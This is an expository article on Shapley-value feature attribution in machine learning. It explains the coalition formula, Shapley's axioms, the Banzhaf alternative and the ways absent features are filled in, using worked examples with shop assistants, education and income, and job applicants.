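# Shapley values as feature attributions: the coalition formula, absent features, and interventional versus conditional expectations

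## Predictions, features and the question an attribution answers

Shapley values are a rule, published by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for dividing a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Since about 2010, machine learning researchers have used the rule for feature attribution, the task of dividing a model's prediction among its inputs, by treating the inputs as players and the prediction as the payoff. The best-known version is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) along with a software package of the same name. Part of the demand for such methods comes from law. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) cites the "right to explanation" in the European Union's data protection regulation and the notices in which American lenders must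 tell refused applicants why they were refused.

### A model, one input and a gap

For the purposes of attribution, a trained model is a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns one number, f(x). Each entry in the list is a feature, such as a person's income or blood pressure, and the output might be a price, a probability or a credit score. A Shapley attribution is defined the same way whether f is a regression with three coefficients or a neural network with millions of weights, but the type of model greatly affects how much computation it takes.

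Lower-case x is the input whose prediction is being explained, and capital X is an input drawn at random from the population. Shapley values divide the difference between the prediction f(x) and the average prediction E[f(X)] among the features. *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) illustrates this with a model that estimates the probability that a driver will crash. The attributions for one driver add up to the difference between that driver's probability and the mean probability over all licence holders. If the mean is 3 per cent and the model gives this driver 10 per cent, the attributions divide 7 percentage points among age, mileage, type of car and the model's other features.

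An attribution is the part of the gap that one feature receives. Writing φᵢ for the attribution of feature i, the requirement is

f(x) = E[f(X)] + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d.

Attributions are in the units of the model's output and can be negative. For example, a driver's long experience might subtract 4 points while a fast car adds 11. Requiring attributions to add up to a given total does not determine them. With two features and a total of 7 points, the splits (7, 0), (3.5, 3.5) and (11, −4) all meet this requirement, so a further condition is needed to choose among them.

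Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, observe that asking how far an input value is responsible for an output makes sense only relative to a specified alternative value. This applies even to linear models. If f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_dx_d, Chen and colleagues point out that treating βᵢxᵢ as the contribution of feature i compares xᵢ with zero, which may not be a meaningful value. In their example, a model uses height, weight and gender. A man's gender receives an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1, although the two versions of the model make identical predictions. Measuring from the average value of each feature removes this discrepancy. Aas and colleagues show that, for a linear model whose features are independent (a condition explained below), the Shapley attribution is βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), the coefficient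 times the feature's distance from its mean, so a person of average height receives an attribution of 0 for height.

The choice of average still matters. LIME, a rival method that fits a simple model around one input, also produces attributions that add up to a difference from a mean, but according to Aas and colleagues, that mean covers only people similar to the driver in question. A driver who is risky by national standards but ordinary among young men with sports cars would be far from the national mean and close to the mean for similar drivers.

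### One prediction or a whole dataset

Everything so far concerns explaining a single prediction, which is usually called local explanation. Global explanation ranks features by their importance to the model across a whole dataset. People often switch from one to the other without noticing. The switch is sometimes legitimate, because a global ranking can be computed directly from local attributions.

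Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, computed attributions for a model of mortality risk trained on 14,407 Americans and 79 features. They averaged the absolute value of each feature's attribution over everyone in the data and showed the averages as a bar chart of importance. They also plotted every person's attribution as a separate dot. The dots showed that many medical measurements had little effect on most people's predicted risk but a very large effect on a few, and these long tails were not visible in the bar chart. A feature that adds 2 points to the score of one person in a hundred and nothing to the others' has the same average as a feature that adds 0.02 to everybody's, but a doctor treating one of the rare patients would want to distinguish the two.

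Other global measures divide up a different quantity. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, apply the Shapley rule to predictive performance. Their method, SAGE, takes the error a model makes when it gives everyone the average prediction, subtracts the error it makes with all its features, and divides the improvement among the features. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) likewise divides the prediction for local explanations and a performance measure, such as R², the share of variation explained, for global ones. Local attributions and performance-based measures can disagree sharply. If a model relies on a feature that is pure noise, that feature may have sizeable local attributions across many predictions, because it affects the output. Its share of the model's accuracy would be negative,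 because the predictions would be better without it.

*Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that global Shapley values can be read as percentages of the variance in a model's output, whereas the meaning of local ones is less clear. This concern has some merit, because if a model's only two features receive +5 and −5, the prediction equals the average and neither attribution can be expressed as a percentage of the difference, even though both features contributed. A local attribution is best read as a number of points above or below the average. The rest of the discussion covers local attributions and the problems that arise when features are correlated.

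### Expectation, distribution and dependence

Most of the argument depends on a few ideas from probability. The example uses a hundred imaginary people, each scored +1 for high or −1 for low on education and on income.

| | Income +1 | Income −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education +1 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Education −1 | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The expectation of a quantity is its average, with each value weighted by how often it occurs. Half the people have income +1 and half have −1, so the expected income is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. The variance is the average squared distance from the expectation. Everyone's income is at distance 1, so the variance is 1. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is also 1.

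The four inner cells, divided by 100, give the joint distribution, which is the probability of each combination, such as 0.45 for high education with high income. The totals give the marginal distributions. The marginal distribution of income is 0.5 for each level and contains no information about education. The conditional distribution of income given high education uses only the top row. Of the 50 people in that row, 45 have high incomes, so the probability of high income is 0.9 rather than 0.5, and the expected income is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

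Two features are dependent when learning one changes the distribution of the other, as it does here. If each cell held 25 people, every row would show the same even split as the totals, and education and income would be independent. Correlation measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, which is one kind of dependence, on a scale from −1 to 1. For variables with mean 0 and variance 1, it equals the average of their product. In the table, 90 people have matching signs and 10 have opposite signs, so the correlation is (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8.

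Zero correlation does not guarantee independence. If a number is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, it has zero correlation with its square, even though it determines the square. Aas and colleagues consider independence very rare in observational data and in machine learning problems generally.

### Education, income and two points to share

A recurring example has two features, education and income. Both are standardised, meaning rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, so a value of 1 is one standard deviation above average. The two features now follow a joint Gaussian (or normal) distribution with correlation 0.8, instead of each taking only two values.

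The joint Gaussian is convenient because its conditional distributions are simple. If two variables have correlation ρ and one is z standard deviations from its mean, the other is on average ρz standard deviations from its own. The textbook chapter *Joint Normal Distributions* applies this to university students' mathematics and reading scores, which have a correlation of 0.7. Mathematics scores have mean 640 and standard deviation 80, and reading scores have mean 610 and standard deviation 70. A student with 720 in mathematics is one standard deviation above the mean, so the expected reading score is 610 + 0.7 × 70 = 659, only 0.7 standard deviations above the mean. Conditioning also reduces the variance, multiplying it by 1 − ρ², as Lancaster University's *The Bivariate Normal Distribution* explains. Among people whose education is 1, then, income has mean 0.8 and variance 1 − 0.64 = 0.36,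 or a standard deviation of 0.6.

The model is f = 2 × income. The data also include education, but the model does not use it, so changing its value never changes the output. We call such a feature unused. The person whose prediction we want to explain has education 1 and income 1. Her prediction is 2, and the average prediction is 0 because average income is 0. The attribution divides this difference of 2 between education and income.

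Should education get any of them?

One can argue that education deserves no credit for the prediction, because the model returns 2 whatever number is entered in the education field. A rejected applicant who took an evening course to change this score would have wasted the fee if their income stayed the same. One can also argue that education deserves some credit, because it carries a good deal of information about the prediction even though the model never uses it. Someone who knew how the model works but nothing about this woman would guess a prediction of 0. After learning only that her education is 1, they would expect her income to be 0.8 and her prediction to be 1.6. The correlation of 0.8 doesn't establish whether schooling raises income, family wealth raises both, or something else explains it, and some writers hold that the answer should depend on this.

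Similar examples are common in the literature. Janzing and colleagues use two binary features that always take the same value, with a model that reads only one of them. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the general linear form, f = βx₂, where the expected value of x₂ given x₁ is αx₁. The education and income example is a case of this form with β = 2 and α = 0.8.

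### The agreed formula and the disputed words

These writers all credit a feature with a weighted average of what it adds to the output as it joins each possible group of the other features. They disagree about what the model outputs for an incomplete group. A function of education and income can't be evaluated on education alone, so some value has to stand in for income. One approach draws the stand-in values without regard to the features that are present, and another draws them given those features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, describe this as often the most consequential modelling choice in a Shapley attribution. The two approaches agree when features are independent but generally differ when features are dependent, and Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe the choice between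 them as a source of controversy.

The vocabulary makes the controversy harder to follow. "Marginal" already had two unrelated meanings: the marginal distribution, named for the margins of a table, and the marginal contribution, an economist's term for what one more player adds. Heskes and colleagues and the 2022 survey of algorithms by Chen and colleagues add a third, using "marginal Shapley values" for those computed by drawing absent features independently of the present ones. Others call the same values "interventional", which also has two meanings. For Janzing and colleagues, the intervention changes the model's inputs and leaves the outside world as it was. Heskes and colleagues want interventions on the real quantities, so that changing someone's education may change her income, and they reserve the word "causal" for the result. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and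 colleagues use "conditional expectation" for both sides of the dispute, one interventional and one observational.

From here on, the terms have these meanings.

| Term | Meaning | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional expectation | the model's average output when absent features take values drawn without regard to the present ones | marginal expectation |
| Conditional expectation | the model's average output when absent features take values drawn given the present ones | observational expectation |
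| Marginal contribution | what a feature adds to the output when it joins a group of others | incremental contribution |
| Baseline | a single reference input whose values stand in for absent features | reference point |
| Unused feature | a feature whose value never changes the model's output | dummy or irrelevant feature |

"SHAP value" is missing from the table because the name does not specify which expectation was used. Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation but, since that is hard to compute, approximated it by assuming that features are independent, which turns it into the interventional one. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes the interventional version as the most common and cites the 2017 paper for it. To interpret the bar for education in a chart of SHAP values for the woman in the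 example, a reader would need to know how the software filled in her missing income.

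## The Shapley formula and the axioms behind it

We assume for now that every group of features has an agreed output, and leave aside what a model returns when a feature such as income is missing. Dividing the prediction among the features is then a problem that game theorists solved long before machine learning researchers took it up.

### What it is worth to play a game

A cooperative game in its simplest form has n players and a function v that assigns a number to every coalition, meaning any subset of the players, including the empty set. The number v(S) is the payoff that the members of S can obtain together. Game theorists call v the characteristic function, while writers on attribution mostly call it the value function. Serrano (2007) explains in *Cooperative Games* that this description leaves out the strategic choices behind each payoff and keeps only what each coalition can get.

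Shapley (1953), in *A value for n-person games*, asked what taking part in a game is worth to a player. Game theory assumed that players could evaluate every prospect that might arise from a game, and he argued that these prospects should include having to play a game. He derived his answer from three axioms and some assumptions inherited from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded the field. These assumptions are that players can transfer utility to one another, as they can money, that they cooperate, and that v represents the game adequately. Transferable utility is a safe assumption in attribution, because a point of predicted probability is worth the same whichever feature receives it. The assumption about v is more demanding, because two games with the same v get the same answer, however else they differ.

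Serrano treats the Shapley value as a recommendation about how to divide a payoff and contrasts it with the core, a prediction about which divisions would last. The core contains every division that no coalition could improve on by leaving, and it can be empty. For example, if any two of three players can claim a prize of 1, then however the three divide it, some pair gets less than 1 in total and would do better alone. The Shapley value gives each player a third. Features cannot leave a model, so the threat of leaving has no obvious counterpart in attribution, but the principle that players who contribute more to their groups should receive more still applies.

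### Three assistants in a shop

A self-service shop takes $50 an hour with nobody on duty. It has three assistants, and its takings depend on which of them are working.

| On duty | Takings per hour, v(S) |
|---|---|
| nobody | 50 |
| 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 55 |
| 3 | 50 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 |
| 1 and 3 | 60 |
| 2 and 3 | 55 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 80 |

The three assistants together raise the takings from $50 to $80, so there is $30 to divide. How much each one adds depends on who is already working. Assistant 1 adds $10 when working alone and $25 when the other two are already there. Paying each assistant what they add alone would give them $10, $5 and $0, which leaves half of the $30 unpaid. If they were each paid what they add to the other two, they would get $25, $20 and $5, for a total of $50, which is more than there is to divide.

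In Shapley's solution, the assistants arrive one at a time, and each receives the resulting increase in takings. An assistant's final share is the average of these amounts over every possible order of arrival.

| Order of arrival | Paid to 1 | Paid to 2 | Paid to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
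| 3, 2, 1 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 16.67 | 11.67 | 1.67 |

Every row adds up to 30, since each increase starts from the takings at which the previous one ended, and so the averages add up to 30 as well (apart from rounding). In symbols, write π for an order and P for the set of players who come before player i in that order. Then

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)], summed over all orders π,

where n! is the number of orders, here 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. Arrival is only a device for averaging. A model reads all its features at once, and the formula does not assume that they come in any real sequence.

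### From orders to coalitions

Listing every order soon becomes impractical, as ten players have 3,628,800 of them. It also repeats calculations. What a player adds depends on who has already arrived, not on the order in which they came, so Assistant 1 adds 25 in both of the orders that put them last. Grouping the orders that share a calculation gives the version of the formula found in most papers.

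Fix a player i and a coalition S that does not contain i. In how many orders does i arrive to find exactly the members of S? They can come in any of |S|! sequences, where |S| is the number of players in S. Player i comes next, and the other n − |S| − 1 players can follow in any of (n − |S| − 1)! sequences. That makes |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! orders, and in all of them player i makes the same marginal contribution, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Dividing by n! turns the count into a share of all the orders:

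φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S without i.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) give the two descriptions side by side in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. With ten players, the coalition formula needs 512 marginal contributions for each player, while averaging over orderings needs several million. In the shop example, the coalition formula needs four for each player, and its weights use 0! = 1.

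| Player | Already present | Marginal contribution | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | 60 − 50 = 10 | 0!2!/3! = 2/6 | 20/6 |
| 1 | 2 | 75 − 55 = 20 | 1!1!/3! = 1/6 | 20/6 |
| 1 | 3 | 60 − 50 = 10 | 1/6 | 10/6 |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 80 − 55 = 25 | 2!0!/3! = 2/6 | 50/6 |
| 2 | nobody | 55 − 50 = 5 | 2/6 | 10/6 |
| 2 | 1 | 75 − 60 = 15 | 1/6 | 15/6 |
| 2 | 3 | 55 − 50 = 5 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
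| 2 | 1 and 3 | 80 − 60 = 20 | 2/6 | 40/6 |
| 3 | nobody | 50 − 50 = 0 | 2/6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 60 − 60 = 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 55 − 55 = 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 80 − 75 = 5 | 2/6 | 10/6 |

The products add up to 100/6 = 16.67 for assistant 1, 70/6 = 11.67 for assistant 2 and 10/6 = 1.67 for assistant 3, as before.

The factorials give each coalition size the same total weight, 1/n, because a player is equally likely to arrive in any position. Coalitions of the same size share this total equally, so the very small and very large ones, which are few, each have a large weight. With eleven players, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/11, while each of the 252 coalitions of five others has a weight of 1/2,772. What a feature adds when no other feature is known, and what it adds when all the others are known, will therefore often dominate its attribution. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023),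 in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, obtain Shapley values another way, by solving a weighted least-squares problem.

### Four properties of a fair division

Averaging over arrivals is one of several plausible procedures. Shapley's stronger argument for it was that his formula is the only one with certain properties. Olsen and colleagues list four of these properties, each a condition on how payoffs relate to v.

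Efficiency requires the payoffs to add up to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the set of all players. For the shop this is 80 − 50 = 30. Many game theorists set v(∅) to zero. Doing so here would not change the payoffs, because subtracting 50 from every entry in the table of takings leaves every marginal contribution unchanged.

Symmetry requires that two players receive the same payoff if they add the same amount as each other to every coalition that contains neither of them.

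Under the dummy property, a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing. Assistant 3 is almost a dummy, with three marginal contributions of zero, but receives $1.67 because they add $5 when they join the other two.

Additivity requires that if two games with the same players, v for the morning's takings and w for the afternoon's, are added together, each player's payoff in the whole-day game v + w must equal the sum of their morning and afternoon payoffs. Olsen and colleagues use a slightly stronger version, linearity, which also covers multiples of a game.

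Shapley needed only three axioms because one of them both fixes the total payoff and gives dummies zero. As Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* words it, if v depends only on which members of a coalition T are present, the payoffs to T's members must add up to v(T). Adding a dummy to T doesn't change the coalition's value, so the total payoff stays the same and the dummy's share must be zero.

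All four conditions concern the game v and not the model f, and Sundararajan and Najmi restate them for the model precisely because the two can come apart. The education and income example shows where. With two players, the formula reduces to

φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)].

The average prediction is 0, so v(∅) = 0, and with both features known the prediction is 2. With income alone it is also 2, because the model does not use education. The formula gives education half of v(education), whatever that value is, and gives income the rest of the 2 points. Although education is an unused feature of the model, it is a dummy player in the game only if v(education) is 0.

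### Why no other rule will do

The Shapley value satisfies all four conditions. In each order of arrival, the players' marginal contributions add up to the full coalition's value. The formula weights all orders equally, a dummy's payoff is an average of zeros, and marginal contributions in v + w are sums of those in v and w. Proving that no other rule satisfies all four conditions is harder, and the usual proof uses a very simple kind of game.

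A unanimity game pays a fixed amount c if every member of a group R is present, and nothing otherwise. It is like a safe with several locks, whose keyholders must all be there to open it. Anyone without a key is a dummy and gets nothing. The keyholders are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal payoffs, and by efficiency these add up to c, so each member of R receives c/|R|. The dummy, symmetry and efficiency axioms therefore determine every payoff in this game, and the proof has not yet used additivity. The Shapley formula gives the same answer, since the last keyholder to arrive collects all of c and each is equally likely to be last.

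Every game is a sum of unanimity games, plus a constant for the empty coalition that nobody earns. The pieces are found by working up from the smallest groups and recording how much each group brings in beyond the pieces of the smaller groups within it. Assistant 1 alone brings in an extra $10 and assistant 2 alone an extra $5. Together they bring in $25, which is $10 more than the sum of their separate amounts, so the pair has a piece of $10. Assistant 3 adds nothing alone or in a pair. The full team brings in $30, and the pieces so far total $25, so the remaining $5 requires all three.

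| Group that must be complete | Amount | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 5 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Total | 30 | 16.67 | 11.67 | 1.67 |

The payoffs for each piece are fixed, and additivity requires the payoffs for the whole game to be their sum, so any rule with the four properties must produce the bottom row. Any other game can be broken up in the same way, although some of the amounts may be negative, as when two assistants hinder each other.

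The table also illustrates what a Shapley attribution contains. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, break a model into effects of single features and interactions among two or more. They show that, with the interventional expectation as value function, a feature's attribution is its own effect plus half of each two-way interaction involving that feature, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. They found this representation without using game theory, so it gives readers a reason for the formula even if they see no sense in treating income as a player.

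One weakness of Shapley values is that a feature's own effect and its share of an interaction can cancel. In an example from Hiabu and colleagues, the model is x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, the features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.3, and the input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7. The first feature's own effect is +0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its attribution is 0. Hiabu and colleagues call this misleading, since x₁ clearly has an effect on the output. The arithmetic is correct, but a reader who sees only the 0 cannot tell x₁ from a feature the model ignores.

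### Removing one axiom at a time

The Shapley value is no longer the only possible rule if we drop any one of the four conditions. The shop example shows how much the results can change under another rule.

| Rule | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | Total | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 16.67 | 11.67 | 1.67 | 30 | none |
| Marginal contributions in the single order 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 30 | symmetry |
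| Equal shares for everyone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | dummy |
| Equal shares for everyone except dummies | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | additivity |
| Plain average of marginal contributions | 16.25 | 11.25 | 1.25 | 28.75 | efficiency |

Using a single order is unfair when nothing distinguishes the players. If a safe opens only with the keys of both player 1 and player 2, the order 1, 2 gives all the value to player 2 just for coming later. Some researchers still give up symmetry deliberately, favouring certain orders so they can use knowledge of which features cause which.

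Equal shares for everyone would be useless for explaining a model, because adding a column of random numbers that the model ignores would reduce the points assigned to income. Splitting equally among everyone except dummies fixes this, but it still gives assistant 3 as much as assistant 1. Additivity is the only one of the four conditions that this rule violates, so the case for using Shapley values instead depends on whether additivity is reasonable.

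### How innocent is additivity?

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) question the additivity axiom, arguing that the sum of two games is not an especially meaningful notion. They add that game theorists have called additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", citing a 1994 textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein. The second phrase comes from an older discussion of Shapley's three axioms, where the other two are symmetry and efficiency.

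The complaint about additivity makes sense when the players are people who bargain. Suppose one job pays $1 if players 1 and 2 both turn up, and another pays $1 if players 2 and 3 do. Taken separately, each job gives its two workers 50 cents each, so additivity gives player 2 a dollar and the others 50 cents each. But if all three negotiate over both jobs at once, players 1 and 3 can together threaten to leave player 2 with nothing, and might reasonably hold out for 67 cents each. Combining two games can create threats that neither game contains, and additivity prevents the payoffs from reflecting them.

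Features do not threaten one another, so this part of the objection hardly applies to attribution. Sums of models also have a clear meaning. A random forest, for example, averages the outputs of many decision trees. When the value function is an expectation, the games for two models add up to the game for their sum, as Kumar and colleagues observe. Additivity then lets someone explain each tree separately and add the results.

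Kumar and colleagues themselves give the best argument for the additivity axiom by showing what could happen to a linear model without it. If f = 100x₁ + 0.01x₂ and the features are independent and each one unit above its mean, the prediction is 100.01 above average. The Shapley value gives 100 to the first feature and 0.01 to the second, matching the coefficients. The rule that splits the total equally among all features except dummies gives each 50.005. Under that rule, every feature with any effect in a linear model with hundreds of features would get the same attribution. They accept that additivity seems necessary if attributions are to mean anything for additive models.

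They object that this benefit does not extend to other models. Suppose a model multiplies its features together, and the features are independent with mean 0. If any feature is absent, the average output is 0, so each of the d features receives an equal share of the prediction, f(x)/d, whatever its value. With two features at 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and both receive 0.5. Raising the first feature by 1 would increase the prediction to only 1.1, whereas raising the second by 1 would increase it to 11. The attributions therefore don't show which change would affect the prediction most.

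This is a fair warning about how to read an attribution, but additivity is not the cause. In the multiplied model, only the full coalition has a nonzero value, so all the features are interchangeable in the game, and symmetry and efficiency alone force an equal split. To distinguish the 10 from the 0.1, a rule would need information that v does not contain, such as how the output responds to small changes in each feature.

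*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) derives the Shapley value by replacing additivity and the dummy property with a condition called strong monotonicity. Under this condition, if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, the player's payoff must be too. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that meets this condition.

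The condition implies that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games gets the same payoff in both. Together with symmetry and efficiency, this is enough to determine the payoffs in the shop example. Assistant 3's marginal contributions are $0, $0, $0 and $5. They would be the same in a simpler game that pays $5 when all three assistants are on duty and nothing otherwise. In that game, symmetry and efficiency give each assistant $1.67, so Assistant 3 must also get $1.67 in the shop.

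If we add to the simpler game the $10 that assistants 1 and 2 earn as a pair, the total becomes $15. Assistant 3 still gets $1.67, and the other two, who are interchangeable, get $6.67 each. Adding the $5 that assistant 2 earns alone raises the total to $20. This does not change what the others contribute, so they keep their payoffs and assistant 2 gets the remaining $11.67. Finally, the $10 that assistant 1 earns alone goes to assistant 1, whose payoff rises to $16.67. The rule of equal shares for everyone except dummies fails Young's test because it pays assistant 3 $10 in the shop and $1.67 in the simpler game, even though assistant 3 contributes the same in both.

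Young thought that requiring a player's payoff to depend only on its own marginal contributions was only slightly stronger than requiring the dummy property. One can still reject this condition, for instance by arguing that a feature's credit should depend on how much the others contribute. But that is a narrower and more concrete question than whether the sum of two games has a meaning.

Explaining a single prediction involves only one game, and the axioms can determine its value without placing requirements on unrelated games. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that it is enough for the axioms to apply to games built by adding and subtracting the given game's own subgames, the versions in which only some of the players count. For example, the $10 that belongs to assistants 1 and 2 as a pair is the takings when only those two count, minus the takings when each counts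 alone, plus the takings of the empty shop, or 75 − 60 − 55 + 50.

### Equal weights and the missing $1.25

The plain average in the table above is the Banzhaf value, which political scientists use to measure power in voting. It gives every coalition of the other players the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or 1/4 in the shop. Assistant 1 gets (10 + 20 + 10 + 25)/4 = $16.25, and the same calculation gives the other two players $11.25 and $1.25. The Banzhaf value still satisfies symmetry, the dummy property and additivity, but its payoffs add up to $28.75, which leaves $1.25 of the $30 undistributed.

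The unanimity pieces show which part of the money is lost. Under equal weights, each member of a group R gets c/2^(|R|−1), because all the other members are present in a fraction 1/2^(|R|−1) of coalitions. The payoffs still add up to c for groups of one or two, but only to three quarters of c for the group of three, so $1.25 of the last $5 is not distributed. The loss grows quickly with the size of the group. If a model multiplied ten independent features with mean 0, the Banzhaf value would distribute about 2 per cent of the prediction among them.

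The weights in the two rules can also be read as beliefs about how a coalition will form. The Shapley weights correspond to the belief that all orders of arrival are equally likely, and the Banzhaf weights to tossing a coin for each of the other players to decide whether they are present. Weber, in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, argues against using the Banzhaf value because the players' beliefs are incompatible with one another. In the shop, each assistant would expect to find both of the others already there with probability 1/4. But when three people arrive one after another, exactly one of them comes last, so these probabilities should add up to 1, not 3/4. Weber argues that this incompatibility is why the Banzhaf value can jump abruptly in voting games with a few large players and a great many small ones.

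Rescaling the Banzhaf payoffs to add up to 30 gives 16.96, 11.74 and 1.30, which is close to the Shapley result in this case. But the scaling factor differs from game to game, so the rescaled rule is no longer additive, and the attributions for a forest would no longer be the average of those for its trees. The shortfall in the unscaled payoffs might not matter to someone who only wants to rank features, but it is a serious defect in a chart meant to account for the whole difference between a prediction and the average. The problem doesn't arise in the example with education and income, because with two players both rules give each marginal contribution a weight of one half.

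## Turning a model into a game: how a feature is made absent

The shop had takings for every possible crew because its assistants can stay at home. Features usually can't be left out of a model's input in the same way. Lundberg and Lee point out that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values. The model directly gives only the full coalition's value, f(x), so we have to choose how to define the values of the other coalitions.

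Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that many explanation methods work by removing features. They describe 26 such methods, including SHAP and LIME, by three choices: how the method removes features, what model behaviour it explains, and how it summarises each feature's influence. The Shapley formula is one option for the third choice and does not determine the other two.

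### Training a new model for each coalition

One way to make a feature absent is to train a separate model on each coalition's features. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, applied the Shapley value to linear regression, where correlated predictors distort the coefficients and can make a useful predictor appear to reduce the explained variation. Their v(S) was the R² of a regression on the predictors in S alone. Kumar and colleagues trace this use of Shapley's averaging to a 1987 paper by William Kruskal.

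R² describes a whole dataset. In 2009, Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Šikonja applied retraining to single predictions. If f_S is the model trained on S alone, and x_S stands for the explained input's values for the features in S, then

v(S) = f_S(x_S).

Suppose the outcome in the education and income example is twice a person's income plus random noise. A regression on education alone would predict 1.6 × education, so v(education) would be 1.6 for the woman whose education is 1.

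Retraining requires a separate model for every coalition, which means 1,024 models for ten features and about 6 × 10²³ for the 79 features of the mortality model described earlier. It also changes what the attribution describes, because the extra models played no part in the original prediction. The attribution measures how much a feature helps a learning procedure, which may differ from the feature's role in one finished model. If a bank had forced its model to give education no weight, the models trained without income would still rely on education, so education would receive credit.

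### Filling in the missing values

The other approaches keep the model and supply values for the absent features. The simplest takes them from a baseline, x′. Writing S̄ for the features outside S,

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_S̄).

Sundararajan and Najmi cite a 2011 paper by Sun and Sundararajan for this version. The baseline might be an all-black image or a typical person. Using an average person as the baseline has two problems. If a feature takes only the values 0 and 1, nobody has the average value. The prediction for the average input can also differ from the average prediction. For example, if income had mean 0 and variance 1 and the model were income squared, its prediction at the average income would be 0, while its average prediction would be 1.

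Replacing the single baseline with a random input R gives

v(S) = E[f(x_S, R_S̄)].

The distribution of R is called the background distribution. Since R takes no account of x_S, this is the interventional expectation. Researchers have used several backgrounds:

- Štrumbelj and Kononenko introduced averaging in 2010 to avoid retraining. Later authors usually describe their background as uniform, with every possible value equally likely, although Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, find it unclear whether they meant this or the distribution of the data.
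- Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, replace an input with an independent random draw. Merrick and Taly describe the method, known as QII, as drawing each absent feature from its own marginal distribution, which breaks the links among the absent features too.
- Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose algorithm in Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, draws all the absent features together from the data, so they keep their links with one another but not with the present features.

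The remaining option is the conditional expectation, with which Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

For the woman in the example, v(education) is 0 with an average baseline or with the population as background, and the attributions are 0 for education and 2 for income. With the conditional expectation, v(education) is 1.6, and the attributions are 0.8 for education and 1.2 for income.

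### One applicant, four answers

Datta and colleagues illustrate their method with a removals firm whose software screens job applicants. Sex and lifting ability are correlated, and the software approves 20 per cent of women. Replacing each woman's recorded sex with a random value does not change this figure, but replacing her recorded lifting ability with a random value raises it. An analyst can conclude that the software relies more on lifting ability than on sex when it assesses women.

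Merrick and Taly illustrate this with numbers. Of every 100 applicants, 50 are men who lift well, 40 are men who don't, and 10 are women who don't. The model outputs 1 for men who lift well and 0 for everyone else. For a man who lifts well, the full coalition is therefore worth 1 in every version of the game.

| Source of absent values | v(∅) | v(sex) | v(lifting) | Credit to sex | Credit to lifting |
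|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform distribution | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Each feature's own marginal | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Joint distribution of the data | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Conditional on present features | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.028 | 0.472 |

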